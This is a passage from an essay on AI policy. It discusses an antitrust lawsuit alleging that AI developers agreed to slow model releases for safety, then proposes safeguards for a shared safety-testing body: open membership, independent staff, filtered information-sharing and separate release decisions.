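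The plaintiffs' hardest task may be to prove an agreement. Saying "Dario is right" in public isn't obviously a promise to delay anything. Sam Altman's reply, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, was about starting work on public confidence in safety without waiting for an exemption. He also promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators, but a company can let evaluators in without delaying a model's release by even a day. The July letter asked the government to act. American law generally protects companies that jointly ask for new rules, even rules that would reduce competition, but that protection doesn't cover a private deal they make in the meantime.

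The companies' later behaviour is mixed evidence. Google released four models in the autumn, which doesn't look like a slowdown. Anthropic did delay pretraining, but described its decision as unilateral. Private messages could change this assessment if the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to obtain them. The plaintiffs would also have to show what they lost, which would mean estimating how good a chatbot would have been if its developer had worked faster.

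By mid-November the court was still dealing with preliminary questions. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and send its part to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to separate it. That decision doesn't indicate whether the companies had an illegal agreement.

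The suit could affect safety work even if it fails. After spending a year answering questions about a few supportive posts, a company's lawyers may advise executives to say nothing to rivals about danger. Officials who want companies to keep sharing warnings therefore have good reason to publish guidance before the court decides.

### Safeguards for a shared body

A body that serves several developers can be set up to avoid many of these problems. Membership should be open to any developer that meets published conditions, with lower fees for small ones. The Frontier Model Forum currently includes no start-ups. If membership in a future body brought early warnings or a certificate that customers demanded, excluding start-ups would be hard to justify.

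The body should have its own staff, who decide what to test and whom to certify. An engineer on loan from Google shouldn't judge a model that competes with Gemini, and after reading a rival's files she shouldn't go straight back to planning Google's next release. Independent staff won't make an illegal agreement between the members legal, but they make it less likely that a safety rule is meant to hurt a competitor.

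The staff also need to filter the information developers share. If one developer reports that its model broke into a replica hospital network, the others should learn how the attack worked and how to test for it. They don't need to know the model's name, its launch date or how much computing power the company used. Members should send security staff to technical meetings and keep sales and product managers out. A lawyer should attend when the subject comes close to future products. Somebody should also write minutes the same day, which makes it much easier to show later that the meeting was about security.

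Finally, each company should make its own decision about release. The body can report that a model failed a test and explain the danger. The developer's safety officer can then use her authority to stop the release without asking whether competitors will do the same. This arrangement protects the companies legally, but it leaves a careless developer free to ignore the result. A public agency with power over every developer would have to stop that release.
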